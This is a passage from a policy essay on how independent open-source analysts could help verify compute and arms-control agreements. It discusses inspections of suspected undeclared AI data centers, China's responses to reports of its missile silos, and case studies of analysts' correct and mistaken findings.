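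The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes intelligence and law enforcement agencies responsible for locating chips. Open-source intelligence is one of their listed tools, alongside whistleblowers, monitoring of power use and challenge inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these four. Six use satellite surveillance, six use challenge inspections, and five use both. However, their table of ways to find hidden chips does not list independent analysts. They also list challenge inspections as a way to check facilities already under control, although a surprise visit would be at least as useful at an undeclared building. They conclude that the proposals focus less on finding hidden capacity than on watching known sites.

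*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready to use now, but warns that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspectorate would therefore have to choose its visits carefully.

### From a suspicious building to an inspection

In the earlier example, a state declared twelve data centers. A foreign analyst might then find what looks like a thirteenth, large enough for 20,000 chips. No existing agreement specifies what should happen next, but the IAEA's practice and the AI proposals suggest a workable sequence of steps.

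The inspectorate would first decide whether the evidence is worth pursuing. It could ask for coordinates, dated images from two companies and the innocent explanations the analyst had considered. Even a clear picture of a data center would rarely be enough, because more than 80 percent of data center power around 2024 went to work other than AI, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. The inspectorate might therefore also require a tender, a shipping record or other evidence linking AI chips to the site. It would then check whether the state had declared the building under another name.

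Next, it could send the images to a team in another country without telling them what the first analyst had concluded. If the accused state is China, that team might come from a country on good terms with Beijing. Suppose the first analyst and the second team would each mistake 1 in 10 ordinary server halls for an AI data center. If their errors were independent, both would make the mistake with only 1 hall in 100. The real figure would be higher, because both may misread a building for the same reason.

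If the second team agreed, the inspectorate would ask the state about the building. The state might admit that it had forgotten to declare the building, or reply that the building holds ordinary servers. It could support that reply with the kind of demonstration Patton and Podvig describe, streaming a walk through the hall and leaving a marker outside for satellites to photograph. But viewers couldn't tell whether workers had removed AI chips the night before.

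Putting the question to a guilty state warns it that it is under suspicion. Twenty thousand H100s fit in 2,500 standard servers weighing about 130 kilograms each. That is 325 tonnes, or around fifteen truckloads, which a determined government could move within days. The inspectorate would need a right like the IAEA's to skip the question when delay would defeat the purpose of the inspection. Without that right, it should at least arrange for satellites to watch the roads before it asks. The power lines and cooling equipment would probably remain, but they would show only what the building could have held.

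Inspectors given access would count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the state's inventory, without needing to see any models or data. If they found undeclared chips, or if the evidence remained ambiguous, they would follow the steps that Baker and colleagues propose for unclear findings. They would investigate the organization more intensively, then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation.

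If the hall held only ordinary servers, the inspectorate should publish that result too. Analysts would learn which features misled them, and readers would learn how much to trust the group that reported the building.

### Rules against hiding sites

Analysts can find a suspicious building only if the state leaves some sign of it visible. The INF and START treaties' rules against hiding objects from satellites go back to the 1972 SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned "deliberate concealment measures". According to Podvig and Eveleth, the negotiators chose to keep the ban broad and not name particular techniques.

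The two sides then had to work out what counted as concealment. In the 1970s, the United States put shelters over its Minuteman missile silos to protect construction work from the weather. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the silos, and in 1977 the United States agreed to make the shelters smaller. China's domes at Yumen would have drawn the same complaint under a similar rule.

A ban on concealment would cause more disputes over data centers than over silos, because every data center has a roof. The ban would have to cover methods of hiding other signs. Wasil and colleagues mention several, including building underground, pumping waste heat into a lake and putting the data center inside a power plant. Because all of these can have ordinary commercial reasons, a fair rule might allow them at declared sites and forbid them everywhere else. Inspectors who found an undeclared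 underground server hall could then report a violation even if the chips had been removed.

Existing bans protect satellites that belong to states, not the companies whose images independent analysts buy. A new agreement could also forbid governments from asking companies to withhold images of their territory in peacetime. Podvig and Eveleth doubt that states would accept a general duty to keep public data available. But they note that others can easily see when a government tries to restrict information, and can consider this when judging its compliance.

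### Too many claims, or too few

An open invitation to report hidden sites could bring in more claims than inspectors can check. Suppose an inspectorate receives 200 claims in a year, of which 10 concern real undeclared data centers, and it can carry out 20 inspections. If it chose sites at random, it would find one of the 10 on average.

Now suppose that the second team of analysts confirms 80 percent of the real sites and 10 percent of the false ones. Suppose also that states can convincingly explain two-thirds of the remaining false leads but none of the real sites. All these numbers are invented, but they show how much the early steps can achieve:

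| Stage | Real sites left | False leads left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| After the second reading | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| After the states' replies | 8 | about 6 | 57% |

The inspectorate could visit all 14 remaining sites and find eight of the ten hidden data centers. It would miss the other two because they were wrongly dismissed in the second reading. It would also have to ask states about 27 buildings, and each question gives a guilty state time to move its chips.

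A state could encourage false reports about a rival to tie up inspectors and embarrass the rival's government. It could even plant false reports about itself, so that true ones would attract less attention. The inspectorate could respond by prioritizing groups whose earlier claims had proved correct. But a strict version of that rule would shut out newcomers, and Eveleth was an undergraduate when he found the silos at Yumen.

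Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the usual model for challenge inspections, the executive council can cancel a request it considers frivolous or abusive if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Only governments may request one, and doing so means publicly accusing another government of cheating.

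If an AI agreement copied this rule, an analyst would have to find a government willing to sponsor her claim. The IAEA's staff can ask a state about something they read in a newspaper, as ElBaradei did a few weeks after the exiles' announcement. An AI inspectorate with the same freedom could follow up a public finding without a government first having to make an accusation.

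## How governments have responded to public findings about them

Independent analysts and the Pentagon have accused China of the same nuclear build-up, so China's responses are the best available test of whether a rival gives outside analysts more credit than officials. If Beijing found the analysts easier to believe, it might answer them differently.

A large limit of this test is that Chinese leaders already knew what they were building at Yumen, so their replies can't show whether a picture convinced them. The replies can only show what officials were willing to deny in public and whether they cared who made the accusation.

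### The first Chinese replies

Two days after the *Washington Post* reported suspected missile silos at Yumen, the editor-in-chief of Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded in *WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41* (2021). He called Jeffrey Lewis an amateur and alleged, without giving evidence, that the *Post* had cooperated with an American think tank to force China to reveal its nuclear plans. He advised Beijing to neither confirm nor deny the report and to let the Western media use their imagination, which he considered part of nuclear deterrence.

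The editor's one technical argument was against Lewis's claim that the silos were probably for the DF-41. He said it made no sense to put a mobile missile in a silo. He may have been right about the DF-41, because the missile China displayed in 2025 was a silo version of the DF-31. But the DF-31 was also originally mobile, so his reasoning was wrong. He admitted that he didn't know whether the sites were silos, and added that states often build decoys alongside real silos, which was close to Lewis's theory of a shell game.

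According to Liu and Huang's *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?*, Chinese military analysts dismissed the report because they thought silos were obsolete and too easy to attack. Some people suggested that the sites were foundations for wind turbines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute writes that state media dismissed the silos as windmills, but at least one state outlet was more careful. The Global Times editorial *US triggers China’s urgency to strengthen nuclear deterrent* (July 27, 2021) mentioned the wind power theory and noted that no official source had confirmed it.

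None of these commentators claimed that the pictures were fake. The wind turbine theory even depended on them being genuine, since it was meant to explain what they showed. The analysts' images therefore persuaded even hostile commentators that somebody was building something large in the desert, and they argued instead about what it was.

The Chinese government itself said almost nothing. The Associated Press asked the foreign ministry on July 30 about the second field, near Hami, and the ministry replied that it was not aware of the situation, Bugos and Masterson report.

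American officials, meanwhile, put the findings to use. About a week after the *Post*'s story, the US disarmament ambassador in Geneva, Robert Wood, called the silos a "great concern" and said the risk of an arms race would grow until China agreed to bilateral talks, according to Larson (2021). In August, Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised the growth of China's arsenal at a meeting of Asian and Pacific foreign ministers. Republicans in Congress said the discoveries confirmed the Trump administration's warnings, and they demanded faster modernization of America's weapons.

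A suspicious official in Beijing could have seen this as the pressure campaign that the editor had described. But a government can exploit a finding that it did nothing to arrange. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg suggest in Good Authority that Washington may have kept quiet about the silos partly to avoid pressure at home for a harder line on China. If they are right, the researchers who found the silos created a problem that American officials had been trying to avoid.

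### How China answered the Pentagon

At a briefing on January 4, 2022, Fu Cong, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, addressed both US officials' claims about China's nuclear expansion and reports of missile silos. He said it was "untrue" that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear capabilities, according to LBC's *China denies reports it is rapidly growing nuclear arsenal* (2022). He was responding partly to a Pentagon forecast that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. He would not confirm the silos, but he didn't call the reports of them untrue. According to *China urges US not to assess nuclear arsenal using satellite images* (Lan Ha, 2022), Fu said he had read conflicting accounts, some describing missile silos and others wind generators, and was in no position to confirm anything.

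Fu thus contradicted the American officials flatly and the researchers only vaguely. He may have considered the researchers more credible, but a simpler explanation is that their claim was easier to check. He could deny a "dramatic" expansion at little risk because the word is imprecise and China keeps the relevant numbers secret. A flat denial of the silos would have been easy to disprove, whoever had reported them, because their coordinates were published and the builders had already removed many of the shelters.

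By January 2022, the removal of the shelters had also made the claim about wind generators a poor excuse. Fu's argument that nobody should estimate the size of China's nuclear force from satellite photos was better, since even Lewis and Eveleth disagreed about how many silos China would fill.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' own account of the briefing, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2022), leaves out this exchange. It describes at length a joint statement on preventing nuclear war that the five recognized nuclear powers had issued the day before, but covers all of Fu's answers to journalists in one sentence, which does not mention silos.

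The Pentagon described the three silo fields in its 2023 report on China's military. China's defense ministry accused the Pentagon of exaggerating and sensationalizing "the nonexistent", which was harsher than anything Chinese officials had said about the researchers. But the ministry was replying to a report on all of China's armed forces, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the ministry did not explicitly confirm or deny the silos.

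In June 2026, journalists asked China's defense ministry about a report that China was still enlarging its nuclear arsenal. The report came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent Swedish institute that publishes yearly estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. The same question mentioned American and Japanese complaints of a massive and secretive build-up. The spokesperson, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, told the "relevant parties" to stop "unfounded speculations and propaganda", according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). Chen did not treat SIPRI more gently than the two governments, though the question had grouped all three together, which made a single answer convenient.

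Fu and the two ministries were evasive, dismissive and sometimes insulting, but none of them said outright that the sites were not missile silos. Their responses fit the narrow claim that evidence anyone can check limits what officials are willing to say better than the view that a rival will treat an outsider's accusation with more respect, which they do little to support.

### What Beijing has acknowledged since 2025

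On November 27, 2025, China published a white paper on arms control, its first comprehensive statement on the subject since researchers had found the silos. As Liang points out, China neither acknowledged nor explained the build-up in the paper. It repeated that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, and it blamed the United States for threatening strategic stability. It also said it was improving its early warning, its ability to respond rapidly and the survivability of its forces. The paper did not mention silos, but new ones could serve at least the last two of those aims, since a missile kept in a silo can be ready to launch quickly and hundreds of silos give an attacker hundreds of targets.

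Chinese state television went further in July 2026, in a documentary featuring Cui Daohu, an officer in a military engineering unit. Cui said that his team had built positions for missiles, which he described as the country's strategic trump cards. He said each finished position allowed China to deploy more strategic weapons and have them ready for combat sooner. RT en Español's *Cartas de triunfo estratégicas* (2026), which drew on a report in the *South China Morning Post*, called this an unusual acknowledgment that China had built new silos.

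Cui did not name the missile, but RT en Español thought his description pointed to the DF-5, an older liquid-fueled type. If so, he was probably talking about the 30 new silos in the mountains farther south, not the 320 in the desert. His remarks confirm that China has been adding launch sites, which its diplomats had avoided saying for five years. They do not go as far as Jutarnji list's *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), which reported in September that China had admitted for the first time what it keeps in its desert silos.

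The long silence is hard to explain if China built the silos to deter an attack, because an enemy has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it. Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that if better American weapons had driven the build-up, China would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. The institute itself attributes the silence to Xi Jinping's concentration of power, which it says has pushed experts aside and made policy less consistent. It also suggests that China may have planned to reveal the fields once it had finished them, but analysts found them first. Cui's statement that his unit completed its project on schedule is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't prove it.

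### When outside estimates suit Beijing

Chinese officials sometimes rely on researchers they would otherwise dismiss. Kristensen and Korda write in *Chinese nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that officials occasionally refer to open-source estimates of China's arsenal in public or in negotiations. They cite one example, a defense ministry text from July 2020 that restated China's refusal to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia. An outside estimate helps officials defend that refusal because it lets them argue that China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two without disclosing a number of their own.

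In 2022, Fu said that China would be happy to join the talks once the United States and Russia had "reduced to our level". China doesn't publish the size of its stockpile, so other governments need an outside estimate to work out what he was asking for. Kristensen and Korda put the stockpile at about 350 warheads in January 2022, when the United States had 3,750. By those figures, the United States would have had to cut its stockpile by more than 90 percent before China joined. If China now has about 600 warheads, as Kristensen and colleagues estimate, the same offer would require an 84 percent cut from 3,750.

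Like the silo figures, these estimates rest partly on Pentagon data, so a Chinese diplomat who would never quote the Pentagon can still use its information by quoting a research institute. This is evidence that independent analysts can make information acceptable to a rival, but it comes from cases in which the information helped Beijing's argument. When SIPRI reported in 2026 that China's arsenal was growing, the defense ministry called it speculation.

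### Satellite pictures in the INF dispute

The details of the INF dispute show why the unclassified pictures that Washington and Moscow produced did not settle it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States said that Russia's 9M729 cruise missile could fly farther than 500 kilometers, while Russia gave its maximum range as 480 kilometers. In January 2019, Russian officers showed the missile's launcher and canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. American officials refused to attend because seeing the canister would not show how far the missile could fly.

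Russia also made accusations, saying that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In February 2019, its defense ministry published a satellite picture of a missile factory in Arizona and claimed that the United States was preparing to produce banned weapons there. Nobody doubted that the factory existed, but the picture could not show what the United States planned to make in it.

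Even a picture of a test might not have revealed a violation. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed under certain conditions, and then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Neither launch would have looked like a violation by itself. Observers had to establish that both tests used the same missile, and the US government relied on evidence that it mostly kept secret.

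The dispute says little about whether rivals trust independent analysts, because the two governments presented the pictures themselves.

### What survey experiments have found

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, used survey experiments to study how commercial satellite images affect public support for leaders and their foreign policies. They found that these images can change people's opinions and, depending on what the images show, can strengthen or weaken the effect of similar information from a government.

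This supports part of the case for independent analysts, since people did not ignore a source outside government. But the experiments tested how citizens judge leaders and policies, not whether a Chinese official would believe an American researcher, or whether people who distrust the United States would still trust its think tanks.

Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, come closer to that second question, although they studied war crimes rather than satellite images. They surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. They chose these countries because none is firmly aligned with the West or its adversaries. They first asked people what they thought of Russia and how much they trusted the United States and the International Criminal Court (ICC). One group then read that the United States had accused Russia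 of war crimes in Ukraine, another read that the ICC had, and a control group read neither accusation.

On average, people who read the American accusation became less likely to believe that Russia had committed war crimes and less willing to support measures such as sanctions. The court's accusation generally moved people in the intended direction, but the average effects were often too small to be statistically significant. It worked best on people who trusted the court and did not already believe that Russia was guilty.

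Bayes' rule can describe a backlash of this kind. In the earlier examples, even a hostile accuser raised the rival's belief slightly, because it was more likely to accuse a guilty state than an innocent one. Suppose instead that a reader in Jakarta thinks the United States mostly makes accusations when it has no real evidence. She puts the probability of an accusation at 0.6 if Russia is guilty and 0.8 if it is innocent. An accusation therefore multiplies her odds of Russia's guilt by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If she started at 50 percent, her belief in Russia's guilt would fall to about 43 percent. The numbers are invented, and some people in the survey may have reacted more from resentment than from calculation.

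Trust in the United States as a source of information fell after its accusation, while trust in the court rose. Chaudoin and Lim warn that each unpopular accusation can make the next one less persuasive. They advise governments such as the United States to send their messages through international organizations.

Independent analysts' credibility probably falls somewhere between Washington's and an international court's, and may depend on who repeats their findings. US Strategic Command's endorsement of the silo reports could have made an American reader more likely to believe them and an Indonesian reader less likely. Chaudoin and Lim did not test endorsements, so this is a guess. If it is correct, a government that wants the world to believe an analyst may do better to say nothing about her work.

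A denial can also help a government even if the accuser doesn't believe it. Chaudoin and Lim describe an experiment by Morse and Pratt (2025), who surveyed the American public and 300 members of the global elite about a country accused of breaking international law. People generally became less willing to punish the country after reading its reply, although a rebuttal from an international organization undid some of the effect. China's wind turbine explanation would not have fooled Strategic Command, but it may have given people elsewhere a reason to doubt the story.

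### Public denial and private belief

A government may have several reasons to publicly reject a finding it believes. It may want to keep its enemies uncertain, as the Global Times editor recommended, or to avoid pressure to join arms control talks. It may also hope that a denial will let its rival stay calm. *Denying the Obvious* calls it "nominal covertness" when a state denies an action that everyone can see it carried out. Scholars disagree about whether such denials help. An earlier survey experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, cited in the article, found no significant difference in how much people wanted to escalate between cases where the other side denied an obvious action and cases where it admitted the action.

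Actions that a government takes to its own disadvantage are better evidence of what it believes. In 2026, the US government asked satellite companies to withhold images of the Middle East, which would have been pointless if it had expected nobody to believe them. Iran let inspectors into Natanz about six months after exiles had exposed the site. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg add that governments may give up some secret operations because they expect private satellites to reveal them. Such decisions would be the best evidence that governments take outside analysts seriously, but they are almost impossible to measure because governments cancel these projects in secret.

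A rival government can also check a finding in ways that survey participants can't. Participants read a few sentences and can't examine the images, so the source's name is one of the few things they can judge by. Officials in Beijing or Washington can use their own satellites, so the source should matter less to them than to the public, at least when the question is whether a building exists. They may also have stronger reasons to ignore the answer, for example if it would embarrass an ally.

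Governments without spy satellites are closer to the public's position. They can buy commercial images but may have few people trained to interpret them. Public opinion can also restrict them. A leader in Ankara or Jakarta might privately accept an American finding but refuse to act on it because voters distrust Washington. If international inspectors confirmed the finding, that leader could act without appearing to follow the United States.

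## How often open-source analysts have been right and wrong

Accounts of open-source analysis mostly give examples of successes and failures, not an error rate. To calculate one, somebody would need to list every claim analysts have made about hidden sites, including those they later dropped, and check each against what was really there. The workshop report *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* discusses at length what makes analysts trustworthy but gives no error rate. Arms Control Wonk's *Open-source intelligence* collects 13 articles and podcast episodes on methods and cases, only one of which, from 2015, is mainly about failures.

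Well-known finds make analysts look more reliable than they are. Suppose analysts publish claims about 50 hidden sites and 40 are right. If six of the ten wrong claims are later taken offline, a reader who counts the rest will find that 40 of 44 were right, or 91 percent instead of 80. If there were 100 hidden sites, the analysts also missed 60, which neither percentage measures.

Even a complete list of right and wrong claims would be weak evidence of any one group's reliability, because most groups make few claims that anyone can later check. A group that is right 70 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of getting at least nine of its first ten claims right.

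One of the few counts of wrong reports concerns North Korea. *Undeclared North Korea*, a 2018 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that news stories and defectors had named more than 65 locations as ballistic missile bases, but concluded that there were only 15 to 20. At least two-thirds of the reported locations were therefore mistakes or duplicates. Some were bases for air defense missiles or rocket launchers, and others were the same base under different place names. People had also "confirmed" reports by citing sources that had copied each other. This was the error rate of raw reports before a specialist sorted them, so it is weak evidence of how often analysts who study images carefully are wrong.

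### A Chinese arsenal from a Hong Kong magazine

In 2011, Phillip Karber, a former senior Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most other estimates were less than a tenth of that. His students had spent three years translating documents and studying satellite images of the tunnels where China keeps missiles, according to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*.

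Hans Kristensen tested the claim that China had 3,000 nuclear weapons against the country's supply of nuclear material. He calculated that so many thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium (Kristensen 2011, *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*). China had only about 1.8 tons of plutonium, enough for 450 to 600 warheads, and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. It would also have kept some of this material in reserve. Kristensen estimated that China had about 240 warheads.

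In *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Jeffrey Lewis describes how he and Gregory Kulacki looked for the origin of Karber's number. Karber had cited Chinese blog posts about an essay that circulated under the name of a student in Singapore. Most of the essay came from an anonymous post on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. The anonymous writer had read only another user's summary of a 1995 article in *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine.

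Kulacki went to Hong Kong and searched the magazine issue by issue until he found the article. Its author seemed to have copied the figures, with small changes, from a 1986 article by an American, Bradley Hahn. Hahn had estimated that bombs made up 44 percent of China's nuclear weapons and strategic missiles 34 percent, while *The Trend* gave 40 and 34 percent. Karber had probably presented an old American estimate as Chinese information. One of the bloggers he cited had already noticed the resemblance.

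The study also misidentified a valley near Kunming as a base for DF-31 missiles, apparently because of a post on a Chinese military forum. Kristensen placed a picture of a DF-31 launcher over the satellite image at the same scale and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for the launcher. He thought the site was probably a munitions depot, and he published its coordinates so that others could check.

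Karber changed his slides but kept the number. A new version attributed a figure of 2,350 warheads to "PRC '95 data". Kulacki (2011) pointed out in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that the blog post Karber cited for this figure named *The Trend* in its first sentence. Kulacki offered to help the students check any other warhead data they had. He did not dispute their work on the tunnels, which made up most of the study.

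Karber's critics were right about China's arsenal in 2011 but less accurate about its future. Kristensen, citing a 2009 US intelligence judgment, wrote that no vast expansion was in sight, but ten years later China was building 320 silos. His group's 2026 estimate of roughly 600 warheads is still only a fifth of the number Karber had suggested.

### The textile factory at Al-Hasakah

In Syria, people using open sources corrected a mistake by officials. From 2009, IAEA experts thought that overhead pictures of a complex at Al-Hasakah resembled plans for a uranium enrichment plant in Libya, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). The plans came from A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a nuclear black market, and showed a large hall with three smaller buildings around it. An investigator quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011) said that even the covered parking was similar.

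The Associated Press (2011) reported the suspicion on November 1, citing a diplomat and a former UN investigator. It said the complex now appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant and investigators had found no sign of nuclear work there, but they still wondered whether Syria had originally built it for centrifuges. Syria had not answered the IAEA's request for a visit.

By then, Lewis had been blogging about the site for a week and had posted a link to the factory's website. A reader who had heard that the factory once used East German machines commented that the Germans should be able to verify this. Paul-Anton Krüger, a German journalist, decided to try. Photographs on the website showed several manufacturers' logos, so he began calling textile companies. One call reached Jürgen Grobe, who had been the chief engineer when the factory was built.

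Grobe described the layout before Krüger sent him the satellite image. The large hall held more than 75,000 spindles, and the three smaller buildings stored cotton, polyester and the finished product. He said he had worked there from 1981 until he handed over the factory in April 1984. Lewis then found an American Landsat satellite image from May 1984 that faintly showed the factory.

Khan made his first documented offer to a foreign customer in January 1984, when construction at Al-Hasakah was already nearly over. The Associated Press' follow-up story, *Engineer*, gave an even earlier completion date of 1981. In Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011), Lewis concluded that the building had always been a textile mill. He had not seen Khan's plans, so he could not say how closely the building resembled them, and he wondered whether somebody had modeled the plans on the factory.

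A mistake of this kind could have been deadly. Israel had bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and people were working at Al-Hasakah.

### North Korea's "undeclared" bases

Others can draw the wrong conclusion from a site that analysts have identified correctly. In a 2018 report, CSIS said it had located 13 missile bases "undeclared" by North Korea and described one of them, Sakkanmol, in detail. Sanger and Broad (2018) wrote in the *New York Times*, in *North Korea Missile Bases Suggest a Great Deception*, that the images suggested North Korea had been deceiving the world. They wrote that it had offered to dismantle one launch site while improving more than a dozen others.

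The next day, 38 North's *The New York Times' Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) pointed out that North Korea had not yet made any agreement with the United States to limit its missile deployments. UN Security Council resolutions did ban North Korea's missile program, but the *Times* had accused the country of deception, not of defying the UN. CSIS had not alleged deception and had reported only minor changes at the Sakkanmol base since 2011. US intelligence had known about the base for years.

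The word "undeclared" contributed to the confusion. In arms control it usually describes something a state was obliged to declare. Joseph Bermudez, who co-wrote the report, told Jung (2018, *North Korea's Sakkanmol missile base still of great threat*) that his team had meant it only in a general sense. CSIS still uses the word, but a later version of its *Undeclared North Korea* adds that the bases have never been part of any denuclearization negotiation with the United States.

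The *Times* defended its story as the work of experts who had analyzed satellite images, according to The Hill's *Trump* (2018). The images could not settle the dispute, which was about whether North Korea had broken a promise, not whether the bases existed.

### Missiles at a Belarusian airfield

A more recent identification held up well, although the analysts made a mistake about a treaty. In December 2025, Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko announced that Russia had deployed Oreshnik missiles in his country, but he did not say where. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads as far as London. In *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, Duitsman, Eveleth and Lewis named the Krichev-6 airfield, 5 kilometers from the Russian border, as the likely site.

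The team began with Lukashenko's hints. He had said that officials considered about 30 sites. Belarus has only 15 old Soviet missile bases that once held a similar missile, so the team added disused airfields to its search. Lukashenko had also said that he preferred a place near Russia's Smolensk region, and denied that the missiles were near Slutsk, where earlier reports had placed them.

A president's hints might be false, so the analysts needed better evidence from the images. In August 2025, workers removed most of a small lumber mill from the airfield and started building. They put a fenced area across the runway, which made the runway unusable for aircraft, and rebuilt the rail terminal. Russia's strategic missile forces use terminals like this, but its army units with shorter-range missiles generally don't. The fenced area was so small that the analysts expected only two or three launchers.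 They warned that their latest sharp, cloudless images were a month old and did not show what some of the construction was for.

Janes, a defense intelligence company, also identified Krichev-6 as the probable site, using an image from November 20. On December 30, Belarus and Russia released video of the missile unit, and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) later concluded that they had probably filmed it at the airfield, according to NV's *Satellite imagery exposes potential Oreshnik missile site in Belarus* (2026). A new satellite image showed heavy vehicles there. Eveleth wrote on X that two or three of the vehicles were probably launchers, RFE/RL reported. He was judging his own prediction, so the official video is stronger evidence.

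The mistake concerned a Russian declaration. Duitsman and colleagues argued that the deployment probably violated New START, which barred both sides from basing treaty-covered weapons abroad. They wrote that Russia had reportedly declared the RS-26, the missile they believe became the Oreshnik, as a modification of an existing missile. Pavel Podvig replied in a comment below the article that Russia had declared it as a prototype of a new one. The correction may not change their conclusion, because either way Russia had declared an intercontinental missile. But analysts had again found the right place and then got a legal detail wrong.

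Some claims remain in dispute long after publication. In September 2024, Reuters' *U.S. researchers find probable launch site of Russia's new nuclear-powered missile* reported that Eveleth and Lewis had found nine launch pads under construction beside a warhead storage site north of Moscow, which they thought were for the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Jamestown Foundation's *Launch Site of Russia’s Mythical Nuclear-Powered ‘Burevestnik’ Cruise Missile Allegedly Found* challenged the identification and called the missile an impossible project. Until there is clear evidence of which missile the pads are for, anyone calculating an error rate would have to decide how to count such a claim.

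### Corrections in public and in secret

Outsiders corrected these public claims quickly, but the corrections often failed to change what the original publisher said:

| Claim | Public by | Rebuttal | Publisher's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China may have 3,000 warheads | September 26, 2011 | Early December 2011 | Karber relabeled a source |
| Syria may have built Al-Hasakah for centrifuges | October 24, 2011 | November 4, 2011 | The Associated Press reported the engineer's account |
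| North Korea's bases suggest a "great deception" | November 12, 2018 | November 13, 2018 | The *Times* stood by its story |
| Russia declared the RS-26 as a modified missile | Late December 2025 | A comment below the article | The authors left the text unchanged |

The dates for Al-Hasakah come from CNS (2011), a list of Lewis's posts compiled by the research center where he worked. The *Washington Post* publicized Karber's study but did not print the letters that Lewis and Kulacki sent in reply. Kristensen worried that most people would remember the headlines about 3,000 warheads and forget the details. An analyst's correction on a specialist blog may satisfy other specialists without reaching the politicians who read the original story.

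Suspicions can last much longer when they are kept secret. Officials had suspected the factory at Al-Hasakah for at least two years before outsiders examined the claim in public and resolved it in 11 days. The IAEA could also have telephoned the manufacturers, but Lewis thought a reporter could do so while attracting less attention. After his first post, three well-informed people told him they already knew about the allegation. He believed the allegation had been quietly influencing policy, because if Syria had admitted to its reactor, some officials would have suspected Syria of protecting a second route to the bomb.

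Lewis considered rumors outside formal intelligence reports especially dangerous because nobody reviews them. In 2005, American officials wrongly feared that North Korea was about to test a nuclear weapon, partly because of a rumor about a reviewing stand for spectators. The stand did not exist and was not in any official briefing, but some officials described it to a reporter as "luxurious".

Formal intelligence estimates can also be badly wrong. In 1984, the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, Kristensen notes. Declassified American estimates from the mid-1990s put the number at 200 to 300, so the agency had overestimated the arsenal by a factor of about three or four. Outside researchers could criticize the projection only after they had seen it.

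These cases can't show whether secret analysis is wrong more often than open-source analysis. Agencies may correct many errors internally, using sources that outsiders lack, and the public learns only about mistakes that somebody leaks or declassifies. But foreign governments rarely see those corrections, so they have little reason to trust an agency's next claim because of them.

### How analysts can reduce errors

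Anyone who doubted Kristensen's reading of the valley near Kunming could use his coordinates to find it and measure the roads. If analysts also gave the catalog number and date of each image, readers could order the same image from its supplier. When a claim depends on documents, listing the sources is just as important. Karber listed his on his slides, so Lewis and Kulacki could trace his number.

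When an analyst writes "likely", readers know that the analyst is uncertain, but not how uncertain. A percentage would show this, and would let readers check the analyst's judgment over time. If a group assigned an 80 percent probability to each of 50 identifications, about 40 should turn out to be right. The group should give a separate percentage for each question. Duitsman and colleagues, for example, could have given a very high probability that the site at Krichev-6 was military, a lower one that it was for the Oreshnik, and a still lower one that the deployment violated a treaty.

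A second reading is most useful if the reader does not know the first analyst's answer. Grobe's account of Al-Hasakah was convincing because he described the buildings before he saw the image. Lewis asked two colleagues to check his comparison of the old Landsat image with a newer one, and they agreed with him. But because they had seen his comparison, they could have repeated his mistake more easily than someone given only the two images. A treaty lawyer could check for other errors, since several were about treaty obligations rather than buildings.

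Analysts have also discussed professional ethics. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian describe an initiative that the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American foundation, began in 2019. The center and Open Nuclear Network published *The Gray Spectrum* (2020), on ethical decisions in the analysis of satellite images and other open sources. A second report, *Feeling the Burden* (2022), covered ethical challenges for analysts and journalists. Even a correct finding can raise ethical questions, because publishing the location of a missile base, for example, could help an enemy attack it.

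Al-Sayed and colleagues think the field still lacks the institutions to apply ethical principles consistently. Human rights investigators are further ahead, because they have guidelines on source quality and accept that a court needs stronger evidence than a newspaper. Nuclear analysts could similarly require stronger evidence for accusing a state of a violation than for asking about an unusual building.

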